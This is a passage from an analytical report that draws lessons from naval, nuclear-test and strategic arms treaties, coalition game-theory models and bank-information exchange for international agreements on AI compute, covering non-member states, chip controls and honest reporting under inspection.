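The system ended because Japan resented its lower ratio and refused to renew the treaties, so cruisers were not the direct cause. Japan had 60 percent of the American allowance in capital ships. When the London treaty closed the cruiser loophole, it gave Japan 60 percent in heavy cruisers too, although the Japanese naval staff had demanded 70. This extended an unpopular ratio to more of the Japanese fleet. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

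The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes, thought the arrangement had until then assured the safety of the Japanese and American home territories. A separate pledge not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Pacific contributed to that safety, so even the Washington treaty covered more than ships.

### Nuclear tests move underground

The Partial Test Ban began as an attempt to ban every nuclear test. American, British and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections they needed to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance.

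After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, testing moved underground. By the usual count, the United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union carried out 715, about two-thirds of them after the treaty. The Kennedy administration had promised its military chiefs a vigorous underground programme in return for their support. The treaty did little to slow weapons development, and underground tests helped to produce the small warheads that caused so much trouble in the 1970s.

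Some of this shift was already under way in 1962, when more than half of American tests took place underground. Nearly all Soviet tests that year were in the atmosphere, so the treaty probably changed Soviet behaviour more. An informal moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after almost three years, but neither superpower tested in the atmosphere after 1963. This contrast suggests that the written commitment strengthened mutual restraint.

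Underground testing, which replaced atmospheric testing under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, was much less harmful to the rest of the world. People's exposure to fallout peaked around 1963 and then dropped steeply, even though France and China stayed outside the treaty and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders, but no party left the treaty because of this.

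Wider limits on nuclear testing came slowly. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons but did not enter into force until 1990. A ban on all tests, opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force. In 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss US allegations that China had resumed testing, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

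### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. Each side could add submarine launchers, up to 710 and 950 respectively, if it dismantled older ones.

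A launcher no longer meant one warhead, however. Engineers had developed the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The agreement did not limit how many each missile could carry. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, estimated both arsenals year by year. Their figures for land-based and submarine missiles add up as follows (the Soviet ones are rougher, because Moscow published almost nothing):

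| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1981 | 1,590 | 7,120 | 2,436 | 7,728 |

In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the historian Stephan Kieninger (2016) blames the agreement for part of this growth. The title comes from a 1969 warning by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who wanted to ban MIRVs. Smith said that if negotiators left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger went ahead without a ban. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. Washington thus accepted fewer launchers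 partly because it expected to win the competition that the agreement still allowed. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, much sooner than the White House had expected.

The dates weaken the claim that SALT I caused the build-up. Kieninger himself reports that President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965 and that its first test was in August 1968. American missile warheads increased by about 1,060 a year from the end of 1970 to the end of 1972, then by about 590 a year over the next five years. If the freeze had driven the increase, one would expect warhead numbers to have grown faster, not slower. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, puts more weight on a delay in the talks, which were due to begin in autumn 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia postponed them for a year, during which the United States successfully tested MIRVs.

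In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), arms control analyst Michael Krepon also attributes MIRVing to the Soviet missile build-up and the decision to target the other side's weapons, which takes a lot of warheads. He notes that the ABM Treaty removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs, overwhelming Soviet defences, but the MIRV build-up continued anyway. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later defended MIRVs as a cheap way to respond when Congress was hostile to military spending.

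SALT I therefore did not start the rise in warheads, but it left the most important part of the competition unrestricted. Putting several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) on each missile was also more dangerous than building more missiles, because one accurate missile could then destroy several enemy missiles in their silos and was itself a tempting target. This gave each side more reason to strike first in a crisis. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, traces the growth of Soviet warheads in the 1970s to MIRVs and describes the massive American build-up in response.

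A better agreement was at least technically possible. Both Kieninger and Krepon think the two governments could have monitored a ban on MIRV flight tests without inspectors. Once testing was complete, they could no longer use satellites to distinguish a missile with one warhead from a missile with several. Krepon also quotes William Hyland, a Kissinger aide, who regretted the decision but doubted that the White House could have persuaded both the Pentagon and Moscow to accept a ban along with tight limits on missile defences. Without the narrow deal, the two governments might realistically have reached no deal at all.

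The freeze's effect is uncertain. According to the FAS account, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based launchers a year during the talks. Another five years at that pace would have added a thousand silos, each of which might later have held a missile with several warheads. But Norris and colleagues estimate that the number of new launchers fell from 308 in 1970 to 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, before the freeze could have had much effect. The Soviet Union may have agreed to a limit that roughly matched what it already planned to build.

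Other benefits are clearer. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, which made later limits easier to check. The ABM Treaty spared both sides an expensive race in defences; the full American programme would have had 12 sites. The two sides also committed to further talks. In 1974 they provisionally agreed to limit each side to 1,320 land- and sea-based missiles with multiple warheads. The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) built explicitly on the 1972 agreements. It never entered into force, though both governments broadly observed its limits for several years.

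### The end of New START

Later treaties counted warheads as well as launchers. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). In 1987, Norris and colleagues estimated the American and Soviet strategic arsenals at 13,002 and 10,442 warheads. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, and the end of the Cold War explains much of the fall. But the treaty did close the gap that had undermined SALT I, by counting every warhead on a deployed missile.

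It also let each side see what the other had. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out over 300 inspections before the arrangement broke down. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation during its war in Ukraine.

New Start expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump gave no formal reply and wanted a better deal that included China, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. China, which had an estimated 600 warheads compared with about 4,000 each for Russia and the United States, refused to join. Experts told Reuters that within a couple of years, Russia and the United States could each deploy hundreds more warheads than the treaty allowed. If that forecast is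 right, the treaty was restraining deployment, but it isn't evidence that either country has since deployed more.

Little has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the American and Russian governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything further. In November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no weapons limits and no date for the talks. The Arms Control Association noticed one small change in Xi Jinping's remarks, which left out China's usual demand that the other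 two countries make deep cuts first.

### Which limits lasted?

In all four cases, governments could count or detect what each treaty limited. They could watch battleships in a shipyard, photograph silos from orbit and pick up the debris of an atmospheric explosion. Negotiators tend to limit only what is easy to check, so effort shifts to the things that rivals can see least well. Cruisers were the exception because they were as visible as battleships. They were also the only one of these substitutes that a treaty in force limited within ten years.

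Slow construction also helped. The *Yamato* took four years to complete, so Japan's rivals had time to respond after the naval limits ended. Satellites could spot silos being built long before a missile was ready.

How well a limit held up seems to have depended more on the threat from the substitute weapon or activity than on how much effort shifted to it. Testing moved almost entirely underground, yet the Partial Test Ban has lasted more than 60 years because underground tests spared other countries most of the fallout and gave neither superpower a sudden advantage. MIRVs, however, threatened the other side's forces, and the launcher freeze lost much of its value within its five-year term.

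Follow-on talks let governments fill gaps in earlier agreements. The London treaty filled gaps in the Washington one, and the successors to SALT I eventually counted warheads, whereas New START expired with no negotiations under way. But governments are more likely to hold talks when relations are already improving, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of the talks from that of better relations. Politics outside the agreements also did a lot to end two of them, through Japan's ambitions in the 1930s and Russia's war in Ukraine.

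### Why compute is a harder case

The closest parallel to MIRVs in AI is better algorithms, because both multiply what each counted launcher or chip can do. The average number of warheads on an American missile rose from 1.1 in 1970 to 4.1 in 1977, while the number of launchers stayed the same. A cap on chips would likewise leave developers free to pursue better algorithms. Those gains would also be harder to stop, because a missile test is visible from outside the country, while an experiment with a new training method can go unnoticed inside an ordinary data centre.

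In other respects the comparison is weak, mainly because compute is commercial. Governments were the only customers for battleships and missile silos, and a limit saved them money. Companies buy most AI chips and use them to sell services, so a cap would reduce their revenue and their governments' tax receipts, and the companies would have good reason to lobby against it. The same chips also serve medicine, science and ordinary business, which makes it difficult to restrict only the dangerous uses. These objections apply much less to a reporting duty, which would let companies keep their chips and customers.

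Compute also grows faster than anything earlier negotiators faced. The number of American land-based missile launchers stayed at 1,054 from 1967 to 1981. If the compute used for frontier systems kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, the length of the SALT I agreement.

Construction is also much faster. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took around four months to build and a planned gigawatt-scale one that should take 12 months. A government that learned of a rival's new site from a satellite image would have months to respond, whereas the navies of the 1930s had years.

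## What happens when some developer states stay outside?

France and China stayed outside the Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for more than a decade, yet the treaty survived. New START expired partly because the United States wanted a deal that included China. How much an outsider matters depends on how it affects the members, and it can hurt them in two main ways.

Free-riding means that an outsider benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Leakage means that the restricted activity moves to states outside the agreement. If members cut their large training runs by 100 and outsiders add 30 as a result, the leakage rate is 30 percent. Free-riding can occur without leakage, since a country gains from its neighbours' cleaner air even if no factory moves across the border.

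### Why coalitions tend to stop at three

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource the treaties are meant to protect. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a simple version of the argument.

Suppose n identical states each choose an amount of restraint, q. Every unit of restraint, by any state, is worth b to every state. A state that restrains itself by q pays (c/2)q², so its payoff is:

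b × (total restraint) − (c/2)q²

The limit on membership follows in five steps:

1. A state acting alone counts only the benefit to itself. It restrains itself until the marginal cost, cq, equals b, so q = b/c.
2. A coalition of k states counts the benefit to all its members, so each chooses q = kb/c. Outsiders stay at b/c.
3. If one member leaves, the other k − 1 members have one state fewer to care about, and each reduces its restraint by b/c. The leaver loses (k − 1)b²/c from this.
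4. The leaver also reduces its own restraint from kb/c to b/c. After subtracting the benefit it used to get from that restraint, it saves (k − 1)²b²/2c.
5. A member therefore stays only if k − 1 is at least (k − 1)²/2, which means that k can't be more than 3.

| Members (k) | Loss from leaving, in units of b²/c | Saving from leaving | Does a member stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
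| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | No |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | No |

With ten states, total restraint would be 10b/c without an agreement and 100b/c if all ten cooperated. A coalition of three would raise it only to 16b/c.

Neither b nor c affects the limit. As Harstad explains, a greater benefit from restraint makes both membership and free-riding more valuable. If governments became more worried about AI, they would restrain themselves more, but this model gives no reason to expect a larger coalition.

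The number three is specific to these cost and benefit functions. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a different model and finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. Real treaties also attract more members than the simple model predicts. *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* (Harstad) reports that the average environmental agreement has about 25 members.

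One explanation is that large treaties require less of each member. Suppose members agree to only a fraction, a, of the extra restraint that would suit the coalition best. The same comparison then gives a maximum size of 1 + 2/a. If a is one half, five states can stay together and add 10b/c to total restraint, compared with 6b/c from three states at full ambition. Economists who study climate treaties have similarly concluded that modest terms can attract enough extra members to be worthwhile. This is a partial defence of the shallow agreements that Downs and colleagues distrusted.

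### When two or three rivals matter

The model's results are fairly encouraging for a deal between only the United States and China. If either state leaves, the agreement ends, and the leaver loses twice as much as it saves. If a third developer state of equal weight joined, all three would be indifferent between staying and leaving, so any small additional advantage from leaving could break up the coalition. In the model, a coalition of four such states would not hold.

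But developer states are also rivals, and they may care about their position relative to each other as well as about total risk. To add this to the model, suppose each of two states loses r for every unit by which its restraint exceeds its rival's, and gains r for every unit by which it falls short. A state acting alone now chooses (b − r)/c, which is less restraint than before. If the two act together, their relative gains and losses cancel out, and they still choose 2b/c each.

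Rivalry therefore increases both the value of an agreement and the temptation to cheat. When r is zero, each state gains 0.5b²/c from the agreement. When r equals b, each gains 2b²/c, because the alternative is a race in which neither restrains itself at all. The reward for secretly breaking the agreement while the other side keeps it also rises from 0.5b²/c to 2b²/c.

Barrett's limit applies when states decide openly whether to join. Harstad treats compliance separately, because a member that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they find out.

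An outside rival weakens the members' restraint even if it never trades with them. In an example with three states, each compares itself with the average of the other two, and r equals b. If one state stays outside, it does not restrain itself at all, and the two members each choose a restraint level of 1.5b/c, compared with 2b/c without rivalry. The effect could be much larger in practice, because the model treats every unit of lead as equally valuable, but a government may believe that a lead of a certain size would decide a conflict.

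### Would a narrower treaty attract more members?

A climate treaty may attract more members if it leaves out an important policy, as Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad argued in 2016. In their model, countries negotiate limits on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. The mechanism works as follows:

1. A country with good green technology can cut emissions cheaply, so other countries ask it to cut more at the next negotiation.
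2. Countries foresee this and invest too little when a negotiation is close. Economists call this the hold-up problem.
3. A long agreement postpones the next negotiation, so it encourages investment. A short one discourages it.
4. The members choose the length of the agreement after they see who has joined. If everybody they expected has come, they sign a long one. If a country is missing, they may sign a short one and wait for it to return.
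5. A country that stays out therefore causes the members to invest less, which leads to more emissions and harms the country itself. This gives it a reason to join.

The largest possible coalition depends on two quantities. One is x, the cost of technology compared with the cost of simply using less energy. The other is δ, the weight that countries put on the next period compared with this one. The coalition can't exceed either of these numbers:

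3 + 2δ/(x − δ)  and  1 + 1/(1 − √((x + δ)/(x + 1)))

The first is the largest coalition that no member wants to leave, and applies when x is greater than δ. The second is the largest coalition whose remaining members would sign a short agreement if one country stayed out. In a larger coalition, one country's absence matters too little for the others to wait for it.

Up to 21 countries can cooperate when they are patient (δ = 0.9) and technology is less expensive (x = 1). The maximum falls to four if technology is more expensive (x = 2), or to five if countries are impatient (δ = 0.5) and x stays at 1. If the treaty also covers investment, or if its length is fixed in advance, the maximum is three.

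States' ability to stay outside complicates the lesson from trade policy, where governments could avoid harmful substitution by covering the right effect. Bagwell and Staiger took membership as given. Harstad points out that when countries can refuse to join, a more complete agreement may achieve less because fewer accept it.

AI fits the model's assumptions poorly. The closest equivalent to green technology is probably safety research or better monitoring tools, which make restraint less of a sacrifice. Better algorithms do the opposite, because a state gives up more by accepting a cap when each chip can do more. A state that expected to negotiate again soon might want better algorithms to make its threat to walk away more credible. A short agreement could then produce a research race between members, which would harm them as much as the outsider.

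The speed of AI research is another difficulty. Eichner analysed a version of the climate model with two clean technologies, one of which takes longer to develop. Countries neglect only the slower one before a negotiation, so if the faster one is cheap enough, the hold-up problem stops mattering and large coalitions are no longer possible. A new training method can take months to develop, whereas a power plant takes years, so the hold-up problem in AI may not be severe enough to keep countries in a coalition. The model also assumes that a free-rider can return in the next period without having done permanent harm, which is doubtful if one period could produce a decisive lead.

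One recommendation that carries over reasonably well is to leave the length of an agreement open until governments know who has joined. If a major developer state stays out, the others could sign for a year and then try again, rather than commit for a decade to terms that suit the outsider.

### Where the bank deposits went

Outsiders benefit from members' restraint, but members can keep their reports among themselves, so a reporting agreement gives outsiders much less to free-ride on. Leakage is a more serious danger than free-riding, and it has been measured in the exchange of bank information.

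In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied how depositors responded, using confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The data were broken down by where the depositors lived, so the researchers could see, for example, how French residents' deposits in Switzerland changed after France and Switzerland signed a treaty.

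A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Deposits from the same country rose in havens that had no treaty with it, and most of the money that moved was not repatriated. The total held in havens was unchanged two years after the crackdown began. Havens with many treaties lost business to havens with few.

A haven that had reached the target of 12 treaties had little reason to sign more, since each gap in its network could attract customers. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing to help ordinary countries collect tax. A complete network would have needed around 11,000 treaties, but Johannesen and Zucman counted only about 1,000 treaties and changes in law that allowed information exchange.

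The treaties were also weak, because a government could request information only about a specific taxpayer it already suspected. The United States made 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Many evaders may have left their money where it was because they thought they were unlikely to be caught. The figures also include companies' deposits and can't show who really owns money held through shell companies, so 11 percent may understate how strongly tax evaders reacted.

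Governments later came much closer to a general duty to report with the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD and G20 initiated in 2014. Under it, tax authorities automatically exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimated that the standard reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5 percent. The paper used data from late 2014 to late 2017 and a method called difference-in-differences. It compared the trend in havens with the trend in other countries, where the standard should not have reduced deposits, and attributed the gap to the policy.

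| | Treaties after 2009 | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | On request, about a named taxpayer | Automatic |
| Main gap | Pairs of countries without a treaty | The United States |
| Change in covered deposits | −11% | −11.5% |
| Where deposits rose | Havens without a treaty with the depositor's country | The United States |

The standard created about 4,000 exchange relationships, but the United States did not join. In the short term, deposits in havens fell by about $45 billion, while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion, according to Casi and colleagues. Dividing the second number by the first would not give a leakage rate, because the two figures don't trace the same money. But it seems clear that one large outsider absorbed a lot of the deposits that the standard was meant to expose.

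Computing capacity takes longer to relocate than bank deposits, which can be transferred in a day, because a new data centre takes months to build and needs a lot of electricity. But a company can rent computing power abroad over the internet without moving any chips, so training runs may move abroad much faster than data centres. The most attractive destinations would probably be states outside the agreement with many chips and good infrastructure, just as the United States attracted money because it already had a large banking system. An agreement that left out the United States or China would therefore be far more exposed to this movement than one that left out a state with few chips.

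Member governments could reduce this leakage by requiring their companies to report large training runs anywhere in the world. A company would then have to change its nationality to avoid reporting, which is much harder than renting chips from a foreign supplier. The rule would not cover foreign companies that were never subject to a member's law.

### Can members contain the outsiders?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, has made one of the most detailed arguments about states that stay outside an agreement. The group believes that superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, would lead to human extinction if built with current methods. On that view, a single reckless project could make everyone else's restraint worthless. If only some states accept limits, the most cautious slow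 down while the others continue, and a state that slows down alone may even raise the overall risk.

The group's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives rough estimates of how quickly other developers would catch up if only some countries paused. The nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and the next developer might take a couple of years if China paused too. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and building superintelligence could take those developers much longer.

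The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways in which outsiders could weaken an agreement without winning the race themselves:

- Researchers could move to a state without limits. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is small, so a few of them would make a difference.
- A member could secretly place its own research in an outside state, which would make the other members less willing to trust each other.
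- Outside companies would avoid the costs of compliance and could charge less. Members' companies would then lobby their governments to leave or stay out.
- Members would have to pay to monitor the outsiders, and small countries would find this especially expensive in the early years.

The draft treaty combines limits on members with measures against non-members. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. Members would keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities, and would not export AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would also ban imports of non-members' AI services and forbid their citizens to help with prohibited research abroad. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, members could progress from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that withdrew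 would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

The group believes an agreement can work without every state if its members control the supply of chips and are prepared to use force. Much of the dispute over partial agreements is about which states must join for one to work.

#### Denying chips

Only a few countries make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and together they could cut off everyone else. Existing chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that can't buy new ones gradually falls behind.

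How much this achieves depends on the size of the training run that members want to prevent. At the draft treaty's rate of 10^22 FLOP a week for 16 H100s, training would take roughly this long:

| Size of training run | With 1,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 11 days | A few hours |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 weeks | Half a day |
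| 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 11 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 31 years | 16 weeks |

A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and make up about 0.005 percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. Chip controls could therefore hardly stop a determined outsider from exceeding the draft's limit, but they could prevent it from training a model a thousand times larger, which matters more if dangerous capabilities require very large runs.

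Public model weights make the lower limit harder to defend. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anybody can download them, so a state outside the agreement would start from those models. If China joined and stopped its companies from releasing stronger models, outsiders would lose an important source of improvements but keep the models they already had.

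The main uncertainty is how quickly outsiders could develop more efficient algorithms. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that such algorithms could eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips, but expects that developing them would take a state with little compute many years, though nobody knows how many. The group also warns that the longer governments wait to sign, the harder it will be to stop outsiders.

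The argument about scarce chips is much weaker if China is the outsider. Finke estimates that Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026, after more than three years of American restrictions. China is trying to replicate every stage of the chip supply chain, although the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes its progress as slow. If it succeeded, it could also supply other outsiders, and members would then lose their main means of pressure on them.

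The United States also does not control the supply chain by itself. An effective ban would need the Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean governments to accept lost sales, either as members or through allied supply-chain pacts. Their interests differ from those of small states that want to free-ride, because Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies would pay much of the cost of enforcement.

#### Rewarding members

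Members could also make joining attractive. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for joint research laboratories, shared AI technology and trade restrictions. In one, by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A small country wanting access to the American and Chinese markets would have a strong reason to sign.

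The coalition model shows roughly how large such rewards would have to be. A coalition of k states holds together only if each member receives a reward of at least (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, in units of b²/c. Two or three states need no reward. If four states matter and all of them join, each needs a reward equal to a third of what it gains from the agreement. With five states, each needs half. Rewards are therefore plausible for a small coalition that wants to add a member or two, but a larger coalition would need much larger ones. Penalties for outsiders have the same effect in the model, though they may provoke retaliation, which the model leaves out.

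Access to chips is a natural reward for joining because outsiders want them and cannot easily make them. But a state that receives chips can keep them if it later leaves. Supervised access to members' data centres, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests, avoids much of this problem because members can cut it off. This access would appeal most to states with little compute, while China already has data centres and would probably be more interested in the chips. If Washington sells those chips under ordinary licences without asking for restraint in return, it will have less to offer in a negotiation.

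The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that rewards and penalties will bring in every state. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how states can deal with holdouts. Sanctions have made North Korea poor, but it still built nuclear weapons. That record might be good enough for a treaty meant to slow the spread of AI capabilities, but it is not good enough if one successful project would be fatal, as the group believes.

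#### Waiting for rivals

Another option is a duty that begins only when specified rivals have accepted it. A government could then ratify an agreement without fear of restraining itself alone. In the coalition model, this eliminates free-riding as long as every state believes the duty won't begin until the condition is met. With ten states, each would get 50b²/c if all ten joined and 9.5b²/c if the agreement failed, so no state would gain by staying out.

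States that have joined may not want to wait for a holdout. If nine states had joined and the tenth refused, each of the nine could still get 41.5b²/c by going ahead without it. The tenth state knows this and can reasonably expect them to drop the condition that all ten join. If they keep the condition, one reluctant government can block the agreement for everybody. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has this problem, since it can't enter into force until all 44 states listed in it have ratified it.

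An agreement's obligations can also depend on risk rather than on who has joined. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers of models above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and governments would pause development only if their AI safety institutes found an unacceptable danger. This makes the treaty easier to accept at first, because a state doesn't have to pause until there is evidence of a threat. But if the evidence appears first in one country, that country may have to pause while its rivals' institutes see no reason to. The treaty would therefore need a rule for accepting other countries' findings. Scholefield and colleagues think it could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

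A membership condition is much more credible when there are only two developer states. If either refuses to join, the other would be restraining itself alone, so it has good reason to carry out its threat to do nothing. The condition becomes less credible once a third developer state matters, because the first two could then benefit from a deal that excludes the third.

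## Will rival states report their computing power honestly?

Under a compute-reporting agreement, a developer state gives its rival information that could be used against it. A list of data centres might calm a nervous government, but it would also help one that wanted to tighten export controls or choose targets for a cyberattack. Honest reporting therefore depends largely on decisions the agreement doesn't cover.

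### When an honest report pays

Let r be the reassurance a state gains from an honest report, compared with saying nothing. It might consist of a calmer rival, or of the rival's own report in return. Let L be the state's loss if the rival uses the report against it, and p the probability that the state gives to this. It reports only if:

r > pL

If r = 3 and L = 10, p must be below 0.3.

Since p is the reporting state's own estimate, a rival with no hostile plans can still fail the test if the reporting state doesn't believe it. The reporting state also has to believe that the rival's future governments will keep its promises. Washington has changed its chip export rules several times since 2022, so one administration's promise about how it would use a report might not reassure Beijing for long.

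A state whose companies hold smuggled chips has more to fear from reporting honestly, because doing so would reveal to the exporting government how many chips had evaded its controls and roughly where to look for the middlemen. Besides reporting honestly or staying silent, such a state can declare only the chips its companies bought lawfully.

Suppose that 4 of the 10 units of L come from exposing the lawful chips and 6 from exposing the smuggled ones. Leaving out the smuggled chips saves the state an expected 6p. But the rival discovers the omission with probability d, which costs the state 5 in lost trust and new sanctions. An honest report is then worth 3 − 10p, an incomplete one is worth 3 − 4p − 5d, and silence is worth nothing:

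| p | Honest report | Incomplete report, d = 0.1 | Incomplete report, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

When the chance of discovery, d, is 0.1, the state files an incomplete report in every row. When d is 0.3, the state is honest at the two lower values of p and silent at the highest. The state prefers honesty to omission only if d is greater than 1.2p, so passing the first test isn't enough. Better checks raise d, but they may also reveal more to the rival, which raises L.

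### Why inspection can break a deal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, though rivals could often have reached the same political settlement for less money by agreeing to limit their arms. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, and the fear of cheating doesn't explain why states so often refuse to do so.

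In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Arming costs k, succeeds with probability λ in a given period, and improves the arming state's position by G. The agreement creates a surplus, S, which the state loses if the other side catches it. A successful attempt becomes obvious, and monitoring detects an unsuccessful one with probability τ. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the agreement deters secret arming when:

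[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

If λ = 0.5, S = 6, G = 10 and k = 1, the condition becomes 3 + 3τ ≥ 4, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon were more valuable, with G = 12, monitoring would have to catch at least two-thirds.

A state that monitors a rival can also learn how to win a war or an arms race against it. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once τ is above 0.5. An agreement is then possible when G is 10 but not when G is 12, because any monitoring strict enough to deter cheating also reveals too much. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, this upper limit on monitoring would disappear, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat.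 Coe and Vaynman get the same main results when they extend the model to let both sides arm.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Both p and L in the inequality were very high. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

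The naval limits between the world wars needed no inspectors, but the great powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. If France had seen these shortages, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The Cold War offers a more hopeful precedent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles that would let inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In 1987 the negotiators agreed on narrower inspections. Inspectors could intrusively monitor missile production at only one facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.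 The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this system, but both sides thought it would detect enough.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but we can't infer from this share how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Other scholars put more weight on what governments want from arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as goals, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of them together in the ABM Treaty. A government that wants an advantage may reject a fair deal even when inspections are harmless. Coe and Vaynman reply that such a government should still prefer to get its advantage using as few resources as possible. They are right, but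 this makes a deal possible only if the rival would concede the advantage in negotiations, and rivals seldom do.

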